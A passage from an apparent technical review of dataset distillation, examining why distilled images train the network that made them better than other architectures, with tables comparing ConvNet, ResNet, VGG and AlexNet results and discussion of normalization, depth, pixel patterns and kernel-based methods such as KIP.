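One of Zhong and Liu's real subsets has 100 images, which makes it possible to test whether the small number of images alone explains the gap between networks. If it did, the gap would be about the same for real and distilled images. ConvNet beats ResNet-50 by 4.9 points on the 100 real images, by 18.6 on FRePo's 100 and by 35.5 on the 100 from trajectory matching. Distillation therefore seems to add about 14 points to the gap for FRePo and 31 for trajectory matching.

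This is the best evidence in the early literature that distilled data suit the architecture that made them, but the 14 points for FRePo are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhao and colleagues measured 26.0% accuracy for ConvNet trained on 100 real images, only 16 points above guessing, so a gap of 4.9 points is nearly a third of what ConvNet learned. (Zhong and Liu's figure may differ, since their training recipe does.) FRePo's gap of 18.6 points is 35% of what ConvNet learns from FRePo's images, which is only a slightly larger share. For trajectory matching the share is 66%, so the conclusion still holds there.

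Distilled images look worse when they are compared with a real set that is equally useful to ConvNet. Zhao and colleagues got 43.4% from ConvNet on 500 random real images, so ConvNet would very probably need well over 1,000 to reach 63%. With that many real images, ResNet-50 is already ahead of ConvNet, but it is 19 or 35 points behind on distilled images that bring ConvNet to the same accuracy. It isn't obvious which comparison is fairer. The earlier one tests whether ResNet-50 loses an unusual share of what ConvNet learns, and this one tests whether a distilled set can replace the larger real set that it matches on ConvNet.

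The control doesn't show what in the distilled data causes the extra gap, and it doesn't compare the two methods on identical networks. Zhong and Liu followed each method's own conventions, using batch normalization in networks trained on FRePo's images and instance normalization in those trained on trajectory matching's. The 18.6 and 35.5 points therefore come from two different versions of ResNet-50. The ConvNets also differ, since FRePo's has up to 512 filters in a layer and trajectory matching's has 128.

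Trajectory matching learns a step size together with the images, but the released files lack its final value, so Zhong and Liu used the initial one. This barely lowered ConvNet's accuracy (63.6%, against 65.3% in the original paper), but it is unknown whether ResNet-50 would have done better with another step size.

ResNet-50 still seems to gain something from the distilled images. Trained on 100 real images, ConvNet reaches about 26% accuracy and ResNet-50 about 21%. Trajectory matching raises ResNet-50's accuracy to 28.1%, but ConvNet's gain is more than five times as large.

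### Why published figures disagree

Anyone who looks up one of these gaps in a second paper may find a very different number. The worst case involves KIP, which distils images for an idealised, infinitely wide network. These are the published accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC:

| Images | Measured by | ConvNet | ResNet | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIP | Cazenavette and colleagues | 47.6 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 24.4 |
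| KIP | Zhou and colleagues | 62.7 | 49.0 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| Trajectory matching | Cazenavette and colleagues | 64.3 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 34.2 |
| Trajectory matching | Zhou and colleagues | 64.4 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 34.2 |
| Trajectory matching | Zhong and Liu | 63.6 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| FRePo | Zhou and colleagues | 65.5 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| FRePo | Zhong and Liu | 63.0 | 55.6 | 61.3 | 59.3 |

AlexNet scores 24.4% on KIP's images in one paper, the lowest of the four networks. In the other paper, it scores 57.2%, which is second best, and VGG comes last.

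A preprocessing mismatch is unlikely to be the cause. KIP uses ZCA whitening, a fixed transformation that removes the correlations between pixels. A network trained on whitened images has to be tested on images whitened in the same way, and software packages implement ZCA differently. Cazenavette and colleagues knew this and used the original KIP whitening code.

Zhou and colleagues downloaded several of the released KIP sets and kept the one whose accuracy matched the original paper. They noticed that their results were much better than the earlier ones and guessed that the starting weights or settings such as the learning rate were responsible. That can't fully explain the differences, because their VGG result is 12 points lower than the earlier one. Their VGG had batch normalization, which may be part of the reason.

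The ConvNets also differ. The 62.7% comes from one with 1,024 filters per layer, while Cazenavette and colleagues usually use 128. Another table in their paper lists 57.6% for KIP on the 128-filter network, exactly ten points above the 47.6% shown here, so one of the two may be a misprint. The cross-architecture test uses 1 IPC according to their text, but 10 according to the caption. The caption must be right, since trajectory matching reaches only 46.3% at 1 IPC.

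For trajectory matching, the three papers agree fairly well except on AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues list AlexNet among the networks without normalization, whereas Zhong and Liu used instance normalization in networks trained on these images. If those networks included AlexNet, the 34.2% and the 56.9% come from different versions of it.

The two values of 34.2% are probably not independent, because their standard deviations also match (2.6 points). For rival methods, Zhou and colleagues generally reported the better of the published value and their own, so one table can mix copied and new results. It is safer to take a method's score from the paper that introduced it. Gaps are comparable only if the preprocessing, normalization layers, network widths and training schedule also match.

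### ImageNet, ResNet-101 and a transformer

The methods above need too much computation, or perform too poorly, for the full ImageNet at its usual resolution. Many recent methods instead follow SRe²L, which separates network training from image optimisation. A teacher network first trains on all the real data and is then frozen. The optimiser adjusts the synthetic images until the teacher assigns them to the right classes and their feature statistics match those stored in the teacher's batch-normalization layers. Finally, the teacher gives the images soft labels, and new student networks train on the labelled images.

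Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation*, tested two methods of this kind with a ResNet-18 teacher. FADRM, from 2025, mixes parts of the original photographs back into the synthetic images. Their own method, DSM, sorts the real images from easy to hard and gives each batch of synthetic images the statistics of one difficulty level. On ImageNet at 50 IPC, which is 50,000 images, the students reached these accuracies in percent:

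| Student | FADRM | DSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| DeiT-Ti | 36.5 | 37.3 |

ResNet-101 does about 4 points better than ResNet-18, the architecture used to make the images, so the reversal seen at 5,000 CIFAR images also occurs here. DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, is 24 points behind. It has half as many weights as ResNet-18, so its size doesn't explain the gap. However, transformers generally need more training images than convolutional networks, and without a result for DeiT-Ti on 50,000 real images, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the distilled data.

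Every score in that table depends on the teacher's soft labels as well as on the images. The trajectory-matching results on CIFAR-10 did not use teacher labels, so the two sets of gaps are not directly comparable. RDED, which also uses teacher labels, gives some idea of how much they contribute. It assembles its images from crops of real photographs without optimising any pixels, and ResNet-18 still reaches 56.5% on ImageNet at 50 IPC.

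Some convolutional networks do as badly as the transformer. In *FD²*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled photographs of 200 bird species to 3 IPC, again with a ResNet-18 teacher and its soft labels. With SRe²L++, an improved version of SRe²L, ResNet-18 scored 60.0% and ResNet-50 64.2%, but ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design that borrows from transformers, scored 28.9%. Using several teachers, as FADRM+ does, did not seem to help ConvNeXt-Tiny, which scored 29.1%.

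On CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class, accuracy varies widely between architectures even with soft labels. DSM scores higher than FADRM on ResNet-18 (54.5% versus 48.2%), but lower on DenseNet-121 (46.0% versus 48.0%) and ResNet-101 (38.4% versus 39.8%). As with trajectory matching in 2022, improving accuracy on the architecture used for distillation did not reliably improve it on others.

Ma and colleagues also distilled CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, an experiment missing from Zhong and Liu's control. On DSM images made with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 reaches 40.2%, which is 14.3 points below ResNet-18. On images made with ResNet-50 itself, it reaches 52.7%. ResNet-50 is thus quite able to learn from 100 distilled images, and most of its deficit came from using data made with another network. (The teacher's labels changed along with the images, so either could be responsible.)

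The advantage of training a network on images distilled with that same network shrinks or disappears on other datasets. At 10 IPC on CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 gains only 2 points from training on its own images. On ImageNette, ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it reaches 65.0% on ResNet-18's images and 62.4% on its own. On ImageWoof, ten breeds of dog, it reaches 40.5% on ResNet-18's images and 34.0% on its own. ResNet-50 may be the worse teacher on ImageWoof, since it reaches 80.3% when trained on all the real images, compared with 85.0% for ResNet-18.

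## Why distilled images fit the network that made them

ResNet-50 differs from ConvNet in its depth, width, shortcuts and often its normalization layers, so a performance gap between the two doesn't show which difference is responsible. Separating the causes requires changing one property at a time, ideally in both the distillation network and the evaluation network. Normalization layers are the easiest to swap and have been tested most thoroughly.

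### Normalization layers

Zhou and colleagues compared 100-image sets distilled from CIFAR-10 by five methods on networks with different normalization layers. DM is Zhao and Bilen's distribution matching method, and "default" is the normalization layer each experiment normally used. The entries are test accuracy in percent.

| Images | ConvNet, default | ConvNet, none | ResNet, default | ResNet, batch | VGG, batch | AlexNet, none |
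|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 53.2 | 36.4 | 42.1 | 34.1 | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| DM | 49.2 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 35.5 | 41.2 | 34.9 |
| Trajectory matching | 64.4 | 41.6 | 49.2 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 34.2 |
| KIP | 62.7 | 58.2 | 49.0 | 45.8 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| FRePo | 65.5 | 65.5 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 61.9 |

DSA, DM and trajectory matching all distil images using a ConvNet with instance normalization. Removing instance normalization from the evaluation network lowers their scores by 14 to 23 points, and AlexNet, which has no normalization in these tests, does just as badly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that instance normalization hurts transfer.

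FRePo scores 65.5% in both columns because both scores come from the same network, so the match doesn't show that its images are unaffected by a change of network. FRePo distils with batch normalization but by default evaluates with no normalization. Its row does show that an unnormalized ConvNet can learn from 100 distilled images, and that images made with one kind of layer can work well without it. FRePo also differs from the three instance-normalized methods in its objective, its wider ConvNet and its use of a pool of networks, and Zhou and colleagues evaluated it in a different software library.

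A fairer comparison keeps FRePo and changes only the normalization layer used in distillation. Replacing batch normalization with instance normalization lowers accuracy by 7 to 9 points, from 65.5% to 56.2% on the unnormalized ConvNet, from 61.9% to 55.3% on AlexNet, and from 57.7% to 50.8% on the batch-normalized ResNet. But AlexNet's 55.3% is still 21 points higher than its accuracy with trajectory matching's images, which also come from an instance-normalized ConvNet. Most of FRePo's advantage on AlexNet must therefore come from something other than the normalization layer.

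Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test in *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study*. They distilled images with two versions of the same ConvNet, one with instance normalization (IN) and one with batch normalization (BN), and trained both versions on each set of images. The four resulting accuracies are enough to calculate the home advantage $h$ defined earlier, which is the average accuracy of the two matched pairs minus that of the mismatched pairs.

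| Dataset, IPC | Method | IN images, IN network | IN images, BN network | BN images, IN network | BN images, BN network | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | DM | 49.5 | 46.2 | 42.1 | 49.7 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | DSA | 51.7 | 43.3 | 34.8 | 45.8 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | Trajectory matching | 63.5 | 47.3 | 50.5 | 54.2 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | DSA | 61.1 | 56.9 | 48.5 | 60.4 | 8.1 |
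| CIFAR-10, 50 | Trajectory matching | 71.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 69.5 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | Trajectory matching | 39.6 | 31.7 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | Trajectory matching | 47.0 | 47.3 | 44.8 | 51.1 | 3.1 |

In every row, the distilled images train a network better when it uses the same normalization layer as the network that made them, so the images are fitted to that layer. This fit weakens as the number of distilled images grows.

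Normalization matters a lot between two ConvNets, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap between ConvNet and ResNet. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on the same images, with each kind of normalization layer. At 10 IPC on CIFAR-10, matching the layer to the one used in distillation raises accuracy by only 1.8 to 3.4 points on average. On the images that trajectory matching distilled with instance normalization, ResNet-18 with instance normalization reaches 44.7%, still 18.8 points below ConvNet with the same kind of layer.

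Instance normalization is a likely reason distilled images fit the network that made them. It cancels the overall brightness and contrast of each image's filter responses, so the output of an instance-normalized ConvNet hardly changes when an image is far too bright or too pale, and the optimisation does little to correct it. A network without instance normalization receives the unusual values uncorrected. Zhou and colleagues found that different normalization layers led to images with very different brightness and contrast. Rescaling finished images to ordinary brightness and contrast before training would test this explanation directly.

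The home advantage also depends on the method. Zhou and colleagues used FRePo to distil CIFAR-100 to one image per class with each of six ConvNets that differed only in normalization, then trained all six networks on each distilled set. Images from the batch-normalized ConvNet were best or joint best for five of the six networks. Between instance and batch normalization, $h$ was only 1.6 points.

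### Depth and width

A hundred images constrain a large network's behaviour less than a small one's, and distillation only has to produce images that work for ConvNet. If this is why other networks do worse, their gap with ConvNet should grow with their size.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with small changes to ConvNet, using trajectory-matching images at 10 IPC. All the networks have instance normalization.

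| Evaluation network | CIFAR-10, distilled | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-100, distilled | CIFAR-100, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, 3 blocks, 128 filters | 63.5 | 86.6 | 38.2 | 57.8 |
| 3 blocks, 256 filters | 64.8 | 88.3 | 39.9 | 62.0 |
| 4 blocks, 128 filters | 59.0 | 87.2 | 34.1 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 44.7 | 92.4 | 26.3 | 66.5 |

Doubling the filters gives ConvNet nearly four times as many weights, and its accuracy after training on the distilled images goes up. Adding a fourth block increases the weights by about 40% but lowers that accuracy by more than 4 points, even though the deeper network is slightly better than the original when both are trained on all the real data. The number of weights therefore can't be the main problem.

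Width doesn't produce much of a home advantage either. Zhou and colleagues distilled CIFAR-100 at 1 IPC with their wide ConvNet and with the narrower one that most other methods use, then tested each network on both sets of images. $h$ lies between −0.7 and 1.4 points across six choices of normalization, and the images from the two networks look almost identical.

The effect of depth is harder to isolate. With trajectory matching's 100 images, Zhong and Liu found a gap of 11 points for VGG-11, 15 for ResNet-18 and 36 for ResNet-50, but these networks differ in much besides depth. Even adding a fourth block to ConvNet changes more than its depth, because the block contains another pooling step, which halves the resolution. Zhou and colleagues found that networks with fewer pooling layers produced distilled images that were blurry or repeated the same object. The images may therefore suit the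 scale at which ConvNet combines neighbouring pixels, as well as its number of layers.

There is also no reverse experiment, with images distilled by the four-block network and tested on the three-block one, so part of the 4-point loss could come from deeper networks being worse at learning from any 100 images, as the ResNets were in Zhong and Liu's tests on real photographs. That can't explain all of the loss for very deep networks, since ResNet-50 gained 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 when the images and labels came from ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18.

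### Fine patterns in the pixels

Most methods let the optimisation set every pixel freely. Xia, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DIVER* that this freedom makes the images fit the network that made them. They say the images pick up textures, edges and noise that help ConvNet in particular and obscure the more general features of a class that would help any network. Their argument rests largely on how distilled images look and on earlier findings that realistic images transfer better. Their remedy is to redraw the finished images with a pretrained image generator.

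Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, found that distilled images contain pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 that real images occupy. They tested images made by BPTT, a method that differentiates through a whole training run. When they clipped the pixels to the normal range, the accuracy of a ConvNet trained on the images fell from 58% to 44%. So a good deal of what ConvNet learns from these images depends on the out-of-range values. To show that this dependence is specific to ConvNet, one would have to train other networks on the original and clipped images and see whether they lose less accuracy.

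Networks of other architectures can still tell what distilled images depict. Yang and colleagues trained four architectures on real photographs and had them classify 100 distilled images from each of four methods. The networks recognised most of the images, and did better on those from BPTT and trajectory matching than on those from gradient and distribution matching. The images' dependence on the network that made them must therefore come from how they affect a network during training.

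Training on distilled images is also easily disrupted. When Yang and colleagues added between 2 and 50 real photographs per class to sets of ten distilled images per class, accuracy fell for some distillation methods. Adding the same photographs to sets of ten real ones per class steadily improved accuracy.

If distilled images fit one network because each pixel can be set freely, restricting the pixels should help other networks most. *Frequency Domain-based Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes each image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and optimises only some of them. According to *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation*, the method keeps the waves that account for most of the variation in the data, which in photographs are mainly the broad ones. On ten-class subsets of ImageNet, this improved average accuracy on AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. But each image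 also takes less storage, which leaves room for more images, so the improvement may come from the extra images rather than from the reduction in fine patterns.

Some evidence suggests that fine detail isn't harmful in itself. *Neural Spectral Decomposition for Dataset Distillation* (2024) builds the whole synthetic set from shared components and reports that this method learns information in every frequency band. Its images still transfer better from ConvNet to other networks than those of trajectory matching or FRePo. The shared components also restrict the pixels, so the restriction itself may improve transfer, whichever frequencies it leaves in.

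*Understanding Dataset Distillation via Spectral Filtering* (2025) found that matching low frequencies alone works much worse than matching high ones, and that extremely high frequencies also hurt performance. These "frequencies" describe correlations between features, and a high one is not necessarily a fine pattern in the pixels, so the finding may be less relevant here than it sounds.

FRePo is the hardest case for the pixel explanation. It puts no constraint of realism on the pixels, yet Zhou and colleagues got natural-looking images that transferred well, whether the optimisation began from photographs or from noise. With ResNet or VGG as the distillation network, the same method gave images that looked very unlike photographs. So free pixels permit strange patterns, but the network and the objective decide whether they appear. (FRePo's images may look smoother than they are, because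 the displayed versions have had their whitening reversed, which tones down fine detail.)

Another approach leaves the pixels unconstrained but loosens the matching requirement. *Dataset Distillation Using Parameter Pruning* (2022) modifies trajectory matching to ignore weights that are hard to match using the synthetic images. This raised ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.2 points, which the paper attributes to those weights no longer distorting the images. Accuracy rose on every network tested, including ConvNet, so the images may simply be better in general.

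### Information from early training

Yang and colleagues also concluded that distilled images teach a network roughly what it learns from real data at the very start of training. They had three kinds of evidence, mainly from experiments on CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC with the usual three-block ConvNet.

They began by comparing the predictions of equally accurate networks. For each of four distillation methods, they looked for ConvNets as accurate as one trained on the distilled images. Some had trained on all the real data but stopped early, after 35 steps (to match gradient matching) to 130 steps (to match BPTT). Others had trained for 100 epochs on small random subsets of the real data. For all four methods, the predictions of networks trained on distilled images matched those of the early-stopped networks more often than those of the networks trained on subsets.

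A ConvNet trained on real data was also tested on the distilled images at every training step. By step 150, it classified all the BPTT and trajectory-matching images correctly, and its accuracy on the other two distilled sets had levelled off at about 70–80%. Its accuracy on real test images was still rising, but what it learned after that step didn't affect its performance on the distilled images.

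The last test measured the curvature of the loss on the distilled images, which indicates how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. For BPTT and trajectory matching, the curvature rose and then fell close to zero within 300 steps, about one and a half passes through the real data. Training on the distilled images from that point would change the network little. For gradient and distribution matching, the curvature fluctuated too much to support any conclusion.

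Individual images can still carry quite specific information. Yang and colleagues retrained the network repeatedly, leaving out one distilled image each time, and recorded which real test photographs it did worse on. One BPTT image mainly helped with yellow cars, and another with cars in car parks or garages. These effects were similar with a different random seed, and fairly similar when 100 real images replaced the other 99 distilled ones, so an image's effect doesn't depend entirely on the rest of its set.

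None of this directly explains the cross-architecture gap, because the training experiments all used ConvNet. If distilled images lack what networks learn later in training, that could explain why ResNet-18 loses the lead it has over ConvNet on the full data, but not why it falls 19 points behind. For ResNet-18 to fall behind, either the architectures would have to learn different things early in training, or the images would have to encode what is learned early in a form that only ConvNet can use.

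### A bound for many training set-ups

One theory asks how many images are needed if a distilled set has to work in many different set-ups. Luo and Xu (2025), in *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation*, later presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, call each combination of optimiser, settings, augmentation and architecture a configuration. They compare two configurations by the largest difference between the weight updates they would make on the same real data at the same weights. The diversity of a family $\mathcal{A}$ of configurations is then

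$$\mathcal{H} = \log N(\mathcal{A}, r),$$

where $N(\mathcal{A}, r)$ is the smallest number of groups of radius $r$ that cover the whole family. For a distilled set of $k$ images, they prove that, with high probability,

$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big| R_a(\mathcal{S}) - R_a(\mathcal{T}) \big| \;\le\; \epsilon + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{H}}{k}} .$$

Here $R_a(\mathcal{S})$ and $R_a(\mathcal{T})$ are the expected test losses after training on distilled and real data in configuration $a$, $C$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is an error that remains however large $k$ becomes. To keep the difference below some target $\epsilon_0$, it is enough to have

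$$k \;\ge\; \frac{C^2\,\mathcal{H}}{(\epsilon_0 - \epsilon)^2}.$$

The required number of images therefore grows linearly with diversity. Since diversity is a logarithm, going from 10 clearly distinct configurations to 100 only doubles that number. Luo and Xu also prove a lower bound of the same form. For a family whose members make sufficiently different updates, some mixture of them produces an average error of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\mathcal{H}/k}$, whatever the distillation algorithm.

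The proof assumes that weight updates and losses are bounded, that updates vary smoothly between configurations, and that training is contractive, so each step brings two runs closer together by a fixed factor. Deep network training generally isn't contractive. Two ConvNets trained on the same photographs from different random weights usually end up with different weights. Luo and Xu acknowledge that the assumption may fail for highly non-convex training. The remaining error $\epsilon$ also includes the mismatch left by the best possible set of $k$ images, which ought to shrink as $k$ grows, although the law treats it as fixed.

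A more basic difficulty for architectures is that the distance between configurations compares updates at weights they have in common. That works for two optimisers training one ConvNet, but a ConvNet and a ResNet have different lists of weights, so it isn't clear what the distance between them would be.

Luo and Xu distil with a ConvNet and test on up to 16 configurations, which combine four architectures, two optimisers, and augmentation on or off. They use $\log M$ instead of measuring $\mathcal{H}$, where $M$ is the number of configurations in a sample. They then plot error against $\sqrt{\log M / k}$ and fit a straight line, which accounts for 80–92% of the variation on MNIST and 66–70% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it accounts for 74% with distribution matching and 63% with DSA, but less than 45% with plain gradient matching or trajectory matching.

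These fits are weak evidence about diversity. The number of images ranges from 2 to 200, so $1/\sqrt{k}$ varies tenfold, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ only doubles between 2 and 16 configurations. Luo and Xu show separately that error falls roughly in line with $1/\sqrt{k}$ for a single configuration, so the combined plot could look fairly straight even if diversity had little effect. The slopes are also inconsistent across datasets. Trajectory matching has by far the steepest slope on MNIST (0.91, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for the other methods) but the shallowest on CIFAR-10 (0.09).

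The law is consistent with the finding that gaps usually shrink as distilled sets grow, but it doesn't show which features of a network the images fit.

### A theory of shared and specific information

Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations...*, analyse what goes into the synthetic data. Their network has two layers and $L$ hidden units, and its inputs are lists of $d$ random numbers. The target depends on only $r$ weighted sums of those numbers:

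$$f^*(x) = \sigma^*\big(\langle \beta_1, x\rangle, \ldots, \langle \beta_r, x\rangle\big).$$

For example, an input might have 1,000 numbers while the right answer depends on just one weighted sum of them. Once a network finds the relevant directions $\beta_1, \ldots, \beta_r$, it only has to learn the function $\sigma^*$ that combines them.

Training has two phases, each with its own distilled set. One gradient step first adjusts the hidden layer, and then the output layer trains while the hidden layer stays fixed. Kinoshita and colleagues prove that gradient matching in the first phase turns each random synthetic input $\tilde x^{(0)}$ into

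$$\tilde x^{(1)} \;\propto\; H\,\tilde x^{(0)} + \text{smaller terms}, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla^2 f^*(x)\big].$$

The matrix $H$ contains the average second derivatives of the target. The target doesn't change along irrelevant directions, so multiplying by $H$ removes them. The synthetic inputs therefore point almost entirely along the relevant directions. About $r^2$ such points are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and when $r = 1$ a single point can be enough.

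The set for the second phase reproduces the weights of one particular output layer, mostly through the set's labels. Kinoshita and colleagues call this part "architecture-specific". Storing both sets takes about $r^2 d + L$ numbers, compared with about $dL$ for the network.

This suggests a more exact version of the early-training idea, in which the first phase records a property of the task that other networks could also use, and information tied to one network enters later. In a simulation with $d = 10$ and $r = 1$, the first distilled point also helped networks with new random starting weights learn a different function of the same weighted sum. An ordinary distilled dataset has to supply both kinds of information with the same few images.

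However, Kinoshita and colleagues build their distilled sets for one fixed set of starting weights and don't analyze transfer between architectures. They suggest, but don't prove, that deeper networks could reuse the first distilled set. Their first-phase result also requires averaging gradients over very many random starts, which removes whatever is specific to any one of them, much as averaging removed the static from Wang and colleagues' digits. It's unknown whether CIFAR-10 images divide this neatly into a shared part and a specific part.

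### Interventions and correlations

Normalization and width are the only properties that experimenters have changed on their own in both the distillation and the evaluation network. Normalization had a clear effect between ConvNets, and width had almost none. In the controlled test of depth, only the evaluation network changed, and it also gained an extra pooling step. Other interventions restrict the pixels or drop hard-to-match weights, but these also change the quality or number of the images. The link between natural-looking images and good transfer is only a correlation. So is the link with early training, because nobody has yet varied how much early or late information the images contain and measured the effect on the gap. The proofs in both theories rely on assumptions that ordinary image networks do not meet. The largest part of the ConvNet–ResNet gap, the 19 points that remain when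 both networks have the same normalization layer, still has no tested explanation.

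## Images distilled for infinitely wide networks

One family of methods replaces the trained distillation network with a formula for what an infinitely wide version of the same design would learn. The formula has no starting weights, so the images can't be tailored to a particular random draw of them, but it still depends on the architecture. KIP, whose CIFAR-10 images gave conflicting results on AlexNet and VGG, is the best-known method of this kind.

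### The effect of one training step

Suppose a network gives a single number $f(x;\theta)$ for an input $x$, and take one gradient step on one training example $x'$ with target $y'$, using squared error. The step moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$, in proportion to the error on $x'$. A small movement of the weights changes the output for some other input $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\,\big(y' - f(x';\theta)\big)\,K_\theta(x, x'), \qquad K_\theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

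The function $K_\theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when a step on $x'$ strongly affects the output for $x$, and zero when the step has no effect.

In a linear model the gradient is the input, so $K(x,x') = x\cdot x'$. The earlier example has a single synthetic point $(3,-1)$ with target 10, a step size of 0.1 and weights that start at zero. For the new input $(1,0)$ the kernel value is 3, so one step raises the output by $0.1 \times 10 \times 3 = 3$, which is the right answer.

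The kernel of an ordinary network depends on its random weights and changes as they train. Both effects fade as the layers get wider. The kernel adds up contributions from many randomly weighted units, so the randomness averages out, and each weight moves so little during training that the kernel hardly changes. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel $K$ is a fixed function, so two ConvNets with different seeds have the same one.

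A ConvNet and a fully connected network have different kernels. The fully connected kernel for two images depends only on their dot products with each other and with themselves, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way doesn't change it. A convolutional kernel depends on which pixels are neighbours. A synthetic image can therefore strongly affect the prediction for a real image under one kernel and only weakly affect it under another.

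### Kernel ridge regression and the KIP loss

When the kernel is fixed, the result of the whole training run has a closed form called kernel ridge regression. For synthetic images $X_s$ with labels $y_s$, the prediction for $x$ is

$$f(x) = K_{xX_s}\,(K_{X_sX_s} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,y_s .$$

According to the survey *Data Distillation* (2023), using the NTK here is equivalent to training the infinitely wide network with squared error for infinitely many steps. With the single point above and $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives $f(x) = x\cdot(3,-1)$, so it recovers the best weights exactly.

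The starting weights still have some effect, because even an infinitely wide network begins with some random output, and training on a few points removes only part of it. The formula gives the average prediction over all random starts. In the linear example that average is right, although a model that started at $(1,1)$ ended at $(3.4, 0.2)$. With squared error, the average loss over many starts is the loss of the average prediction plus the variance around it, and this approach minimizes only the first term.

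Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020), in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, put the formula in place of the inner loop. Their method, Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), minimizes

$$L(X_s, y_s) = \tfrac12\,\big\lVert\, y_t - K_{X_tX_s}(K_{X_sX_s} + \lambda I)^{-1}y_s \,\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $X_t$ is a batch of real images and $y_t$ their labels. The matrix $K_{X_tX_s}$ holds the kernel value for each pair of a real and a synthetic image, and $K_{X_sX_s}$ does the same for pairs of synthetic images. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable. Each label is a list with one entry per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output. At every step, KIP draws a new batch of real images, computes $L$, and adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images, and optionally their labels, to lower $L$.

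Nguyen, Chen and Lee prove that, for a linear kernel, this procedure converges and needs only as many synthetic points as there are classes to reproduce a best linear classifier for the full data. Ten classes would need only ten images, regardless of the number of pixels in each. This agrees with the earlier linear result for known starting weights, since ridge regression behaves like training from zero weights.

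They also introduced Label Solve, which leaves the images as real photographs and changes only the labels. The loss is quadratic in $y_s$, so the best labels have a closed form,

$$y_s^* = \big(K_{X_tX_s}(K_{X_sX_s}+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)^{+}\,y_t ,$$

where $+$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one, and $X_t$ is now the entire training set.

The 2020 experiments mostly used fully connected kernels, which take little compute. Convolution and pooling require much more compute for each kernel value, because the calculation must track correlations between pixels. Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks* that one GPU would need 460 seconds for a single KIP step with 100 synthetic and 5,000 real images. They used hundreds of GPUs at once.

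### From the kernel to a finite ConvNet

Nguyen and colleagues distilled images with the kernel of a ConvNet much like the usual one. It has an extra convolution, which they added by accident and which made little difference, and it has no instance normalization, since they had to remove that to use the infinite-width formula. They then trained finite ConvNets, with 1,024 filters per layer, on the results. Accuracies are in percent:

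| Dataset, IPC | Best kernel score in the main results | Kernel score of the set used | Finite ConvNet | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 49.9 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 68.6 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 34.9 | 33.8 | 15.7 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 49.5 | 45.7 | 28.3 | 17.4 |

The drop compares the network with kernel regression on the same distilled set. The third column is the network's accuracy plus the published drop. The best kernel scores in the main results come from different sets of images, because the sets with the best kernel scores were not the ones that trained networks best. Subtracting the network's accuracy from those scores would give 12 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but would not compare the two methods on the same images.

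A KIP set picked for its kernel score would usually lose more accuracy than the published drops show. For each row, Nguyen and colleagues tried several versions of the distilled set, up to 12 checkpoints of each, and a range of training settings, and kept whichever combination gave a network the highest accuracy on held-out images.

The architecture stays the same here, so the drop is separate from the cross-architecture gap. On real images, the finite ConvNet performs about as well as its kernel. When trained on all of CIFAR-10, the kernel reaches 83.2% and the finite ConvNet 82.1% with squared error, or 84.4% with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The kernel's accuracy on small random subsets implies about 26% for 100 real images, and Zhao and colleagues measured 26.0% with their ConvNet. Most of the drop on CIFAR-10 therefore probably comes from fitting the images to the kernel,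 rather than from finite ConvNets being worse learners.

The results on CIFAR-100 are less clear. Label Solve loses 12.0 points at 1 IPC and 14.2 at 10 IPC, even though its images are ordinary photographs, so strange pixels can't fully explain KIP's loss of 17 to 18 points. On CIFAR-10, Label Solve loses 1.4, 4.3 and 3.9 points at the three sizes, which is nearly as much as KIP loses at the two larger sizes.

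### Whitening, labels, width and normalization

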